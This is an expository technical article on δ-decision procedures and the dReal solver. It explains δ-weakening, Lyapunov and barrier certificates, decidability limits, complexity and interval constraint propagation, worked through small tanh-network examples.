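# Delta-Decision Procedures and the dReal Solver for Verifying Smooth Neural Networks

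## Smooth networks, certificates and the question put to the solver

dReal is a computer program that searches for solutions to constraints over the real numbers. It is an SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"): it takes a logical combination of constraints and determines whether any choice of values satisfies it. Many SMT solvers for the reals accept only linear or polynomial constraints. dReal also accepts functions such as exp, sin and tanh, so a user can give it a neural network built from smooth curves together with the physics of the machine that the network steers.

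dReal gives one of two answers. "Unsat" is exact and means that the constraints have no solution. "δ-sat" is weaker and guarantees a solution only when every constraint is relaxed by δ, a small positive number that the user picks. Researchers have applied dReal and its sister tool dReach to cars, stability proofs and perception networks. How much such a result shows about safety depends on the exact question, the region it covers and the size of δ.

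### From a network to a formula

A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. The layer turns an input vector x into f(Ax + b), and the next layer takes the result as its own input. Each row of A belongs to one neuron, which forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a bias and passes the total through f. Early verification work concentrated on the activation ReLU(x) = max(0, x), whose graph consists of two straight pieces. A smooth network uses curves instead, typically the sigmoid σ or the hyperbolic tangent:

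σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x))

The sigmoid maps every real number into the interval (0, 1), and tanh maps it into (−1, 1). The last layer usually has no activation and outputs weighted sums.

Verification needs a precise claim. Nobody can write down a formula for which pictures show a dog, and as Bollig remarks, anyone who could would probably not need the network. Other properties do have formulas. One can require that small changes to an image leave its label alone, or that a steering command stays within limits for every position in a given range. Such claims mostly take the form "for every input x in the box X, the output N(x) is acceptable", where a box is a product of intervals, one per input. Since a solver searches for solutions, the user hands it the negation:

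∃ x ∈ X : N(x) is bad

If this formula has no solution, the claim holds at every point of the box, which testing could not establish because the box has infinitely many points. If it has a solution, that x is a counterexample, and an engineer can confirm the failure by running the network on it.

A toy network from Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, makes this concrete. It has three inputs between 0 and 1 and mixes two ReLU neurons with a sigmoid:

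f₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), f₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₃), y = 4σ(f₁ − f₂)

Their query is whether y can lie between 1 and 2. It can, because setting all inputs to zero gives y = 4σ(0) = 2. The query is therefore satisfiable, or "sat", and the point (0, 0, 0) is the witness. If the query is instead whether y can reach 3, it is unsatisfiable, or "unsat", because f₁ − f₂ always stays within [−1, 1], so y never exceeds 4σ(1) ≈ 2.92. One line of arithmetic is enough here, but with several layers of neurons the ranges interact, and a program has to do the calculation.

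Isac and colleagues call a verification algorithm sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it stops on every query. A wrong "sat" wastes an engineer's time, but a wrong "unsat" is worse for safety because it certifies a network that can fail.

### Systems that move

Bounding a single output is rarely enough for a controller, which acts again and again on a machine whose state changes in response. The standard model is a dynamical system, a state vector x (positions, speeds, angles) with a rule for its rate of change:

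ẋ = f(x)

If a network h computes the control input, the rule becomes ẋ = f(x, h(x)), which is called the closed loop. A trajectory x(t) is the path the state follows from a given start. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so the system stays there. By convention, we shift the coordinates to put the equilibrium at the origin.

Many machines also switch between modes, and a hybrid system combines these discrete jumps with continuous motion. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) define its parts in *Verisig*. In each mode q, the state x follows that mode's equation, ẋ = f_q(x, u), where u is the control input. An invariant is a condition that holds as long as the system remains in the mode. A guard is a condition on the variables that permits a jump to another mode, and a reset gives the variables new values at the jump. A thermostat has two modes, heating and idle, with a different temperature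 equation in each and guards at, say, 19 and 21 degrees. Its resets leave the temperature as it is, because switching the heater does not change it instantly. For a bouncing ball, the reset reverses the velocity at impact.

Verisig represents a smooth network as a hybrid system. The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so a network with L layers of N neurons becomes a system with L + 1 modes and 2N continuous variables. Ivanov and colleagues combine this system with the model of the machine that the network controls, so tools for hybrid systems, such as dReach, can analyse the two together.

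The property to prove is usually that every trajectory from an initial set X₀ avoids an unsafe set U at all times t ≥ 0. This is awkward for a solver because the trajectories are infinitely long and the equations rarely have closed-form solutions.

### Certificates

A certificate is a function on states whose properties, checked point by point, imply the claim about all trajectories. The problem then no longer involves time and reduces to a formula over a box, of the same kind as the network query.

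For stability the certificate is a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. On a region D around the origin, a differentiable function V has to satisfy

V(0) = 0, and for every other x in D: V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0

The product ∇V(x) · f(x) is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory through x. V is positive away from the origin and decreases along trajectories, like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction. If such a V exists, trajectories that start close enough to the origin stay close and converge to it.

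How close is close enough is a separate matter. A region of attraction is a set R of starting states from which the system is certain to return:

x(0) ∈ R implies x(t) → 0 as t → ∞

A safe choice for R is a set {x ∈ D : V(x) ≤ c}, with c small enough that the whole set lies strictly inside D. V cannot rise above c along a trajectory that starts in this set, so the trajectory cannot leave it. Taking R = D is wrong in general, because a trajectory can leave D while V is still decreasing, and nothing constrains it outside D. Verifying the Lyapunov conditions on D therefore certifies a smaller set than D, sometimes a much smaller one.

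For safety the analogous object is a barrier certificate, a differentiable function B with

B(x) ≤ 0 on X₀, B(x) > 0 on U, and ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

The surface B = 0 separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. Every trajectory that touches it moves back toward the initial side, so none can cross to the unsafe side.

Both definitions are easy to negate, so the user can ask the solver for a counterexample. For a Lyapunov function, this is a point x ≠ 0 in D with V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x) · f(x) ≥ 0, and "unsat" proves the conditions on all of D. The controller inside f may be a network, and so may V or B. If V or B is a network, the formula contains its derivatives as well as its values. The derivative of a tanh neuron contains the factor 1 − tanh², so the expression grows quickly with the number of neurons.

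### Guess, refute, retrain

None of this gives a method for finding V. There are recipes for linear systems, but finding a certificate by hand for a nonlinear system takes skill and luck. The counterexample-guided loop instead uses machine learning to fit a candidate, often a small smooth network, so that the conditions hold on a sample of states. The solver then checks the negated conditions over the whole region. If it returns a point where the original conditions fail, the program adds that point, often with some neighbours, to the sample, and the cycle repeats. If the solver returns "unsat", the loop stops with a proof that the conditions hold over the whole region.

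The learner in this loop needs no guarantee, because the proof rests entirely on the solver's last answer. It can overfit or start from a poor guess without weakening the final certificate. However, the loop is not guaranteed to end. The learner may never produce a valid candidate, and a point that fails only because of the solver's tolerance can send a good candidate back for retraining.

### Why exact answers are not on offer

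Ideally the solver would be sound and complete on such formulas, but whether that is possible depends on which functions they contain. A class of formulas is decidable if one algorithm halts with the right answer on every formula in the class. Alfred Tarski proved that polynomial constraints over the reals are decidable, and later algorithms, such as the classic cylindrical algebraic decomposition, run in time doubly exponential in the size of the input. ReLU networks are easier still. Bollig's notes prove that existential queries about them are NP-complete, like Boolean satisfiability.

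Adding sine to real arithmetic makes it undecidable. The zeros of sine are evenly spaced, so a formula can use them to single out the integers, and no algorithm decides polynomial equations over the integers. The exponential function has no such zeros, and Tarski's question of whether the reals with exp are decidable is still open. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) recounts the best known result, Macintyre and Wilkie's 1996 theorem that they are decidable if the real form of Schanuel's conjecture holds, and gives a new proof under the same assumption. The conjecture states that for any n real numbers with no linear relation over the rationals, at least n of the numbers and their exponentials are linked by no polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

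Smooth networks inherit the problem, because y = σ(z) is the same constraint as y · (e^z + 1) = e^z. Ivanov and colleagues used this rewriting to show that if arithmetic with exp is decidable, so is the verification of sigmoid networks with rational weights. Isac and colleagues proved a converse, with a proviso that summaries tend to drop. Their networks may also contain a less common activation, NLReLU(x) = ln(max(0, x) + 1). They need it to recover the logarithm from the other activations, through an identity valid for 0 < x < 1:

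σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x)

With ln, one can define multiplication and exp, which together lead to Tarski's problem. For networks that use just sigmoid and tanh, only the first direction has been proved, so verifying them could in principle be easier. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) links the decidability of training sigmoid networks, which is a different problem from verifying them, to the existential part of arithmetic with exp.

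Ivanov and colleagues also proved that verifying networks with one hidden layer is decidable outright, under conditions they call mild. One condition is that e^b is rational for every bias b in the hidden layer. The biases of a trained network are stored as rational numbers, and e raised to a non-zero rational power is never rational, so every non-zero bias violates this condition. An engineer would first have to change each of these biases slightly, to the logarithm of a rational number close to e^b, and the bounds of the input box need similar treatment.

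The discussion above concerns an algorithm that works in every case, but many individual queries are easy, as the toy network showed. A program that computes tighter and tighter bounds on the largest output will settle any query whose threshold differs from that maximum. If the threshold exactly equals the maximum, the bounds keep closing in on it and the program never stops.

### The bargain

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, proposed that solvers need not resolve exact ties. Their δ-weakening of a formula replaces each equation f = 0 by |f| ≤ δ, and an inequality f ≥ 0 becomes in effect f ≥ −δ. The solver must then return "unsat", meaning that the original formula has no solution, or "δ-sat", meaning that the weakened one has a solution. When both are true, either answer is allowed. Under these rules, there is an algorithm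 that always stops with a correct answer, provided that every variable ranges over a bounded interval. It handles sine as well as exp.

The toy network shows how this freedom can cause a false alarm. Its output y never exceeds 2.92, so it cannot reach 3. If the query "can y reach 3?" is written as the single constraint 4σ(f₁ − f₂) ≥ 3, then δ = 0.1 weakens it to 4σ(f₁ − f₂) ≥ 2.9. The weakened constraint has solutions, so the solver may return δ-sat even though the original has none. With δ = 0.05 the threshold is 2.95, which is still above 2.92, so the solver must return unsat.

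Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) also use a tolerance. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, they write that the decidability of exact verification for activations like tanh "rests on contested hypotheses", and they study a version with a gap. The answer must be yes if some input brings the output within δ of the bad region and no if every output stays more than 2δ away, and instances in between are excluded by assumption. They prove that this version is decidable but NP-complete for sigmoid and tanh, even with at most six neurons per layer. dReal, by contrast, excludes no formula, and on borderline ones it may return either answer.

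Gao and colleagues argue that the weaker answer is useful in itself, because a system that a small perturbation would make unsafe "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". This argument is persuasive when δ loosens a physical quantity, such as the distance to a wall. It is less persuasive when δ loosens the equation that defines a neuron deep inside a network, or the requirement that V decrease, because that slack need not match any disturbance the machine could meet.

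## What a δ-decision guarantees

The function f(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x − 1) is a small network with one input and two tanh neurons. Its graph is a single bump. On the interval [−2, 2] it peaks at x = 0.5, where its value is 2 tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.92423. Suppose the output has to stay below 0.925. The query for a violation is

∃ x ∈ [−2, 2] : f(x) ≥ 0.925

This has no solution, but the peak misses the threshold by only 0.00077. A program that calculates with rounded numbers may or may not detect the gap, depending on its precision. The theory behind dReal defines which answers are correct at a given tolerance.

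### The functions and formulas it covers

Because a computer cannot store a number such as √2 exactly, computable analysis represents it by a procedure that gives, for any i, a rational number within 2^(−i) of it. Gao and colleagues build on this idea, calling a real function f computable if some program, given such a procedure for x, can output f(x) to within 2^(−i) for any requested i. Addition, multiplication, absolute value, min, max, exp and sin are all computable, and so is any composition of them. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are therefore computable, which is why Ivanov and colleagues could conclude that the reachability question for sigmoid networks has a δ-decision procedure. Solutions of differential equations are also computable if the equation is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its right-hand side changes at most c times as fast as the state does, for some constant c.

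Every computable function has to be continuous. For example, suppose a step function is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, and x is exactly 0. The program receives approximations of x such as 0.01 and then 0.0001, but no finite number of them rules out that x is slightly negative, so the program can never determine which value to output.

On a closed, bounded box a computable function also has a modulus of continuity. This is a rule m, itself computable, that translates a desired accuracy of the output into a sufficient accuracy of the input:

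‖x − y‖ < 2^(−m(i)) implies |f(x) − f(y)| < 2^(−i)

The same rule has to work everywhere in the box. In the running example, m(i) = i works because the slope of f always lies between −1 and 1. Each tanh has a slope between 0 and 1, and f subtracts one from the other.

The formulas are bounded sentences. Each begins with "there exists" for every variable, with the variable confined to an interval that has finite rational endpoints, and continues with any and/or combination of constraints that compare a computable function with zero. Gao and colleagues first bring such a sentence into a standard form that contains only equations:

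∃ x ∈ I : ⋀ᵢ ⋁ⱼ fᵢⱼ(x) = 0

The symbol ⋀ means that every clause i must hold, and ⋁ that at least one equation j within the clause must hold. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 becomes an equation through a slack variable v, which takes up whatever g has to spare: g(x) − v = 0, with v between 0 and some number larger than the maximum of g. For a strict inequality the range of v leaves out 0. The running query turns into

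∃ x ∈ [−2, 2], v ∈ [0, 1] : f(x) − 0.925 − v = 0

The δ-weakening φ^δ replaces each equation fᵢⱼ(x) = 0 of the standard form with |fᵢⱼ(x)| ≤ δ. The example becomes |f(x) − 0.925 − v| ≤ δ. Since v cannot be negative, this has a solution exactly when f(x) ≥ 0.925 − δ for some x in the interval. The variables keep their ranges, so any solution of φ^δ still lies inside the user's box. Any solution of φ also solves φ^δ.

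### The theorem and its proof

Let φ be a bounded sentence over any finite collection of computable functions, and let δ be a positive rational number. By the theorem, there is an algorithm that always stops and correctly returns either unsat (φ is false) or δ-sat (φ^δ is true).

The proof uses an algorithm that searches a grid. After rescaling every variable to [0, 1], the algorithm uses the moduli of continuity to find a distance ε so small that no fᵢⱼ changes by as much as δ/4 between two points closer than ε. It then builds a finite grid with a point within ε of every point in the box. At each grid point a, it computes an approximation f̃ᵢⱼ(a) of every fᵢⱼ(a) with an error below δ/8. It replaces each equation with the test |f̃ᵢⱼ(a)| < δ/2, which compares two rational numbers and so needs no further rounding, and checks whether the whole and/or combination holds at a.

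Suppose that it does hold at some grid point. Every equation that passed the test satisfies

|fᵢⱼ(a)| < δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8

which is less than δ, so a solves the weakened sentence and δ-sat is correct. (If a sits on an endpoint that the user's interval leaves out, a point just inside will do, because the function is continuous and 3δ/8 of the tolerance is still unused.)

Now suppose that the combination fails at every grid point. At each a there is then a clause in which every equation failed the test, so that

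|fᵢⱼ(a)| > δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8

for all j in that clause. Take any x in the box, on the grid or off it. Some grid point a lies within ε, and moving from a to x changes each function by less than δ/4. Hence |fᵢⱼ(x)| > 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8 for every j in the clause that failed at a. None of these functions is zero at x, so x does not solve φ. Since x was arbitrary, φ is false and the algorithm may return unsat. The modulus of continuity carries the whole weight here, because it turns finitely many evaluations into a statement about infinitely many points.

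### Near misses

One can follow the algorithm by hand on the running example. Without the slack variable, the test at a grid point a becomes f̃(a) > 0.925 − δ/2, and a spacing of δ/4 is fine enough because the slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. With δ = 0.001, the grid has 16,001 points. The following results come from applying the definitions and this test at three tolerances.

| δ | weakened constraint | solutions in [−2, 2] | permitted answers | answer of the grid algorithm |
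|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | f(x) ≥ 0.915 | yes | unsat or δ-sat | δ-sat |
| 0.001 | f(x) ≥ 0.924 | yes, x from about 0.482 to 0.518 | unsat or δ-sat | unsat |
| 0.0001 | f(x) ≥ 0.9249 | none | unsat | unsat |

At δ = 0.001, either answer would be correct. The grid algorithm returns unsat because its test requires a computed value above 0.9245, and the evaluation error is too small to raise the computed peak above that threshold. A different δ-complete procedure (one that always stops with a correct unsat or a correct δ-sat) could return δ-sat with the point x = 0.5. Two correct solvers can therefore return different answers to the same query at the same tolerance.

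The point x = 0.5 would then be a spurious δ-counterexample, meaning a point that satisfies the weakened formula but violates the original one. When the original query is false, every point returned with δ-sat is spurious. Spurious points can also occur when the query is true. If the threshold is 0.924 instead of 0.925, then x = 0.5 is a real solution, but with δ = 0.001 a solver may return x = 0.46, where f is only 0.92307. The user can detect a spurious point by evaluating the original constraint there with enough precision. The counterexample is real if the constraint holds. Otherwise, the user knows only that this particular point is harmless.

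After a δ-sat answer, the query can be run again with a smaller δ. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026), which describes another solving method with δ-weakening, starts at a large value such as δ = 1 and halves it after every δ-sat. Starting from δ = 1 on the running example, the twelfth run has δ = 2^(−11) ≈ 0.00049, which is smaller than the gap, so the solver returns unsat by then at the latest. On an exact tie, the routine may never return unsat. The query "f(x) > 2 tanh(0.5)" is false because f reaches that value and never exceeds it, yet its weakening is true for every positive δ.

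Gao and colleagues call a sentence δ-robust if the truth of its weakening implies its own truth. Such a sentence is either true or still false after weakening, so a δ-sat answer establishes that it is true. The running query is δ-robust at 0.0001 but not at 0.001. For robust sentences, the perturbed truth value converges to the original one as δ goes to zero, as *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (2025) shows for a related class of formulas. There is no general way to check robustness before choosing δ, because if no algorithm can decide the truth of the sentences in some class, none can decide which of them are δ-robust.

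### The same δ in a different formula

The tolerance is absolute and applies to the constraints as the user wrote them. Multiplying the running constraint by 1000 gives 1000 · f(x) ≥ 925, which has the same solutions. But δ = 0.001 now lowers the threshold for f by only a millionth, so the answer has to be unsat.

Splitting a formula has the opposite effect. Users often give each neuron its own variable, here y₁ = tanh(x) and y₂ = tanh(x − 1), and then ask for y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0.925. The weakening loosens each of these three constraints by δ, so a solution exists whenever f(x) ≥ 0.925 − 3δ. With δ = 0.0003, the solver must return unsat on the single-constraint version because 0.9247 is above the peak, but it may return δ-sat on the split version because 0.9241 is below it. In a deep network, the weights of later layers can also magnify the slack of earlier neurons, so the effective tolerance at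 the output may be many times δ.

Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013) give an even plainer case in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*. The sentence "some x in [0, 2] satisfies x − 1 = 0" remains true under small perturbations. If the same equation is written twice, joined by "and", arbitrarily small perturbations can make the sentence false, because the two copies can shift in different directions and no longer share a solution. Logically equivalent formulas can therefore differ in robustness, and a report that gives δ without the encoding leaves the actual tolerance unknown.

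### Sentences with "for all"

The grid proof covers sentences that contain only "there exists". Many design questions combine it with "for all", such as whether some controller setting works for all states. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) extends the result to any alternation of bounded quantifiers, using a different proof that turns the whole sentence into one number.

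They write every constraint as t > 0 or t ≥ 0, and an equation t = 0 as −|t| ≥ 0. Then they replace "and" by the minimum, "or" by the maximum, "for all x" by the minimum over x and "there exists x" by the maximum over x. The result α(φ) is a computable number. If it is positive, φ is true, and if it is negative, φ is false. Consider the question whether some shift c between 1 and 2 keeps tanh(x) − tanh(x − c) at or below 0.9 for all x in [−2, 2]. Its number is

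α = max over c of min over x of (0.9 − tanh(x) + tanh(x − c))

For each c the worst x is c/2, and the best c is 1, so α = 0.9 − 2 tanh(0.5) ≈ −0.024. No shift works, and a δ-decision procedure must return that answer at any tolerance below 0.024.

A program cannot in general determine whether a computable number is exactly zero, but it can always pick a true statement from the overlapping pair α > 0 and α < δ. It computes α to within about δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2. If the result is at least δ/2, then α is above δ/4, so φ is true and the procedure answers "true". If the result is smaller, then α is below 3δ/4, and the procedure answers "δ-false". This means that the δ-strengthening of φ, which replaces t > 0 or t ≥ 0 with t > δ or t ≥ δ, is false. Applying the procedure to the negated sentence gives "false" or "δ-true" instead, which are the unsat and δ-sat answers.

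The choice between the weakening and the strengthening depends on which answer has to be exact. Gao (2014), in *Descriptive Control Theory*, recommends the weakening for confirming that a property holds and the strengthening for finding parameters. Checking a given controller means searching for violations, so the solver must be reliable when it reports none. Finding a controller requires a guarantee that the one returned works, which a weakened search cannot give.

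### What it costs

The grid algorithm is enough to prove that a procedure exists, but it is impractical for a network with many inputs, because ten inputs with 16,001 grid values each give about 10^42 points. dReal instead searches with intervals and discards whole regions at a time.

The δ-decision problem for "there exists" sentences is NP-complete when the functions can be evaluated in polynomial time, as polynomials, exp and sin can. It is in NP because a suitable grid point is a short certificate. The point's coordinates need only polynomially many digits, and a verifier can evaluate the formula there to within δ/8 and check the test. To prove hardness, Gao and colleagues translate Boolean formulas into constraints over the reals. A true variable becomes x > 0 and a false one x < −1, with x in [−2, 2]. If δ is below 1/2, the loosened conditions x > −δ and x < −1 + δ still exclude each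 other, so the tolerance does not make the Boolean problem easier. Isac and colleagues cite the same classification for computing the range of a network's output up to an error ε.

Gao and colleagues require the functions in the formulas to come from a fixed collection, because nesting functions without limit can make the computation needed to evaluate them grow exponentially. This matters for deep networks because every layer adds another level of nesting. Giving each neuron its own variable keeps the expressions shallow, but the slack then builds up as described above.

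When the formulas contain solutions of Lipschitz-continuous differential equations, the δ-decision problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE is widely believed to be larger than NP. Computing the solution of a single such equation can already be this hard. Alternating quantifiers also make the problem harder. With functions like exp and sin and n alternating blocks of quantifiers, beginning with "there exists", the problem is complete for the n-th level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP.

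The δ-decision problem is still far easier than the exact problem, which no algorithm can solve for formulas with sine. But when it is NP-complete, a query with only a few dozen variables can take too long to solve, as happened in some of the later cases.

### Why the variables need bounds

On an unbounded domain, the grid would be infinite and a function may have no modulus of continuity. The exponential function has none on the whole real line, because the step that keeps its change below δ/4 shrinks toward zero as x grows. Gao and colleagues show that this limit is not specific to the proof, using the halting problem of deciding whether a given computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

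For each program, let a be the sum of 2^(−i) over every i such that the program has stopped within i steps. If the program never stops, a is 0. Otherwise a is positive, though tiny if the program runs for a long time. The number is computable, because running the program for k steps determines a to within 2^(−k). If the program stops, the equation a · x = 1 has the real solution x = 1/a. If it never stops, the left side is 0 for all x, so the equation has no solution even with a tolerance of 0.1. A δ-decision procedure for unbounded x would therefore solve the halting problem.

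Restricting x to [0, 1000] removes the difficulty. The procedure then needs a only to a fixed accuracy, which it can get by running the program for a fixed number of steps. If the program stops much later, the query has no solution in the range. The tolerance is just as necessary as the bound. The constraint a = 0 has no variables to bound, yet deciding it exactly would again solve the halting problem. Both arguments rely on specially constructed numbers, and Gao and colleagues left open whether formulas with only +, × and sin would suffice.

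### What was known before 2012

Tolerating perturbations to escape undecidability was an established idea by then. Franek and colleagues trace it to Martin Fränzle's 1999 work on the safety of hybrid systems, and say Stefan Ratschan was apparently the first to apply it to decision procedures for the real numbers. The underlying analysis is in Ratschan's *Quantified Constraints Under Perturbation* (2002), which gives every sentence a "degree of truth", formed with minima for "and" and "for all" and maxima for "or" and "there exists". This is the same construction as α(φ). Ratschan proved that small perturbations leave the truth value of a sentence unchanged exactly when its degree of truth is not zero.

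Ratschan's later *Efficient Solving of Quantified Inequality Constraints over the Real Numbers* builds a solver on this result. The solver tries to prove the sentence and its negation in parallel, stopping with the exact truth value on every stable input. On an unstable input it may run forever. The running query has a degree of truth of −0.00077, so the solver would eventually refute it without a chosen δ. On "f(x) > 2 tanh(0.5)" it would never finish. The manual of RSolver, a program from this line of work, describes the same behaviour in terms of "robust" and "fragile" constraints. According to the manual, nearly fragile constraints can exhaust floating-point precision, in which case the program stops with an error message.

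Gao and colleagues added guaranteed termination on every bounded input, a wider class of functions, and the complexity bounds. Equations had also been loosened before. Ratschan's solver accepts only inequalities, so its users had to write f = 0 as |f| ≤ ε and choose ε themselves. In the 2012 theory, the user states the exact equation, and the loosening is part of what a δ-sat answer means. This is an improvement because an unsat answer now applies to the exact equation.

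Neither approach can confirm that an equation has a solution. Franek and colleagues give the simple example x = 0 on [−10, 10]. Written as −|x| ≥ 0, its strengthening is false for every positive δ, so the procedure with strengthening may always answer "δ-false". Their own method relies on x being negative at one end of the interval and positive at the other, which means that a continuous function must cross zero in between. They extend this to several variables with the topological degree, an integer used in place of the sign change. The method accepts sentences with no equations or with at least as many equations as variables to solve for. A network query with one equation per neuron has too many variables, because the inputs have no equations, but the method accepts the same query written as one nested inequality, which contains no equations.

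Another way to avoid a numerical δ is to define robustness as openness. A property of a system is robust if it still holds under all sufficiently small changes, with no fixed threshold for how small they must be. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) develops a complete proof system for hybrid systems on this basis.

Ratschan considers unstable inputs pathological, and mentions a model in which a random constraint is stable with probability one. But constraints from stability proofs are not random. For a Lyapunov function V, the rate of change ∇V · f is zero at the equilibrium x = 0 because f is zero there, and V decreases arbitrarily slowly nearby. The query "is there a state x ≠ 0 with ∇V(x) · f(x) ≥ 0?" therefore has a degree of truth of exactly zero even when V is valid. For every δ > 0, the δ-weakened query has solutions near the origin, so a correct solver may return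 δ-sat with a spurious point. To get a definite answer, the user has to exclude a small region around the equilibrium from the query.

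## How dReal searches, shown on a two-neuron network

dReal computes with intervals rather than the single points used by the grid algorithm, so one calculation can rule out an entire region. Its method, interval constraint propagation (ICP), has roots in the interval versions of Newton's method that numerical analysts developed from the 1960s on.

The function f(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x − 1) on [−2, 2] serves again as the example, this time with a threshold that is easier to work with by hand:

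∃ x ∈ [−2, 2] : f(x) ≥ 1

The maximum of f is about 0.924, which is below 1, so the query has no solution. dReal could correctly return δ-sat only if δ were about 0.076 or more.

### Computing with intervals

An interval extension of f is a rule ♯f that takes a box B and returns an interval containing every value that f takes on B. The interval may be too wide but never too narrow. The natural extension comes from replacing each operation in the formula with its interval version. For sums and differences,

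[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four endpoint products. Since tanh is increasing, it maps [a, b] to [tanh a, tanh b]. A solver rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so floating-point error cannot push a true value out of the interval.

On [0.375, 0.5], the natural extension of f gives

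tanh(x) ∈ [0.358, 0.462], tanh(x − 1) ∈ [−0.555, −0.462], so f(x) ∈ [0.820, 1.017]

The true range of f there is only [0.913, 0.924]. The computed interval is about 17 times as wide, and because it reaches past 1, it does not rule out a solution. The value 1.017 would require x = 0.5 in the first tanh and x = 0.375 in the second. The overestimate occurs because x appears twice in the formula and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as if they varied independently, an effect called interval dependency.

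Rewriting a formula so that each variable occurs only once removes the effect. Here an identity for hyperbolic functions does it:

f(x) = 2 sinh(1) / (cosh(2x − 1) + cosh(1))

One interval evaluation of this form over all of [−2, 2] gives the exact maximum and refutes the query. Netz (2015) applies the same idea to polynomials in *Using Horner Schemes to Improve the Efficiency and Precision* by factoring out variables. On [0, 1], for instance, the natural extension of x² − x is [−1, 1], while that of x(x − 1) is [−1, 0]. Nobody has such an identity for a trained network, where every input feeds every neuron in the first layer and each of those feeds every neuron in the second.

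Splitting also reduces dependency, because the ends of a short interval are close together. Suppose a program only evaluates f on a box, discards the box if the upper bound is below 1, and otherwise cuts it in half. Starting from [−2, 2], it drops [−2, 0] immediately, since the bound there is 0.995, and it drops [1, 2] soon after. Around the peak it has to cut down to boxes of width 1/16. It examines only 23 boxes with one input, but each further input multiplies the number of boxes.

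### Shrinking a box with the constraint

dReal also uses the constraint to tighten the ranges of the variables. A contractor is an operation that shrinks a box without removing any solution. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with x − y² = 0 for x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y were between 2 and 4, then x − y² would be at most −2, so the upper half of y's range can go. A sharper contractor solves the equation for y, obtains y² ∈ [1, 2], and cuts y to [1, 1.415] at once.

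The standard way to do this mechanically is the forward-backward contractor. *Contractors*, a chapter in the manual for IBEX, the C++ library that dReal 4 relies on, describes its two steps. The forward step computes an interval for each operation in the formula, from the variables up to the final result. The backward step imposes the constraint on that result and works back down to the variables, narrowing each interval on the way.

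The first pass on the example goes as follows. The forward step gives

tanh(x) ∈ [−0.964, 0.964] and tanh(x − 1) ∈ [−0.995, 0.762]

The difference between the two neurons' outputs must be at least 1. For the first neuron, tanh(x) ≥ 1 + tanh(x − 1) ≥ 1 − 0.9951 = 0.0049, and inverting tanh gives x ≥ 0.005. For the second neuron, tanh(x − 1) ≤ tanh(x) − 1 ≤ 0.964 − 1 = −0.036, so x − 1 ≤ −0.036 and x ≤ 0.964. One pass cuts the box from [−2, 2] to [0.005, 0.964]. Repeating the calculation gives the following bounds.

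| pass | box before | new lower bound | new upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, 2] | 0.005 | 0.964 |
| 2 | [0.005, 0.964] | 0.245 | 0.740 |
| 3 | [0.245, 0.740] | 0.379 | 0.611 |
| 4 | [0.379, 0.611] | 0.483 | 0.509 |
| 5 | [0.483, 0.509] | 0.582 | 0.408 |

In the fifth pass, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. No x satisfies both, so the box is empty and dReal returns unsat without splitting.

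Dependency still reduces accuracy here. Each pass pairs the first tanh at one end of the box with the second tanh at the other end, so one pass is not enough. The advantage over splitting alone is that each pass brings the two ends closer together, which makes the next pass more accurate. According to IBEX's manual, contraction loses accuracy as variables occur more often in an expression.

The intervals for the two neurons are intermediate results within a single constraint, so they have no tolerances of their own. This run therefore avoids the slack that builds up when the user writes one equation per neuron.

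Close queries take much longer. With the earlier threshold of 0.925, the same loop needs about fifty passes, because near x = 0.5 each pass moves a bound by only about 0.001. Solvers therefore stop shrinking the box when progress becomes small. IBEX does this with a "fixpoint ratio". At the default of 0.1 for its simple loop, a reduction that removes less than a tenth of a variable's range does not trigger another round. On the 0.925 query, that rule would stop the shrinking while the box is still about 0.2 wide. Stopping early is safe because contractors never remove a solution, but the solver then has to do more splitting.

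### The search as a whole

The combination of contractors and splitting is called branch-and-prune. For constraints g₁ = 0, …, g_m = 0 that must all hold, it runs as follows:

```
stack ← { the initial box }
while the stack is not empty:
    take a box B from the stack
    repeat
        for each constraint g_i:  B ← Prune(B, g_i)
    until B hardly changes
    if B is empty:
        go on to the next box
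    if the interval ♯g_i(B) is wider than δ for some i:
        split B in two and put both parts on the stack
    else:
        return δ-sat, together with B
return unsat
```

This scheme can handle inequalities through the slack variables of the standard form, or directly, since a forward-backward contractor can impose "at least 0" as easily as "equal to 0".

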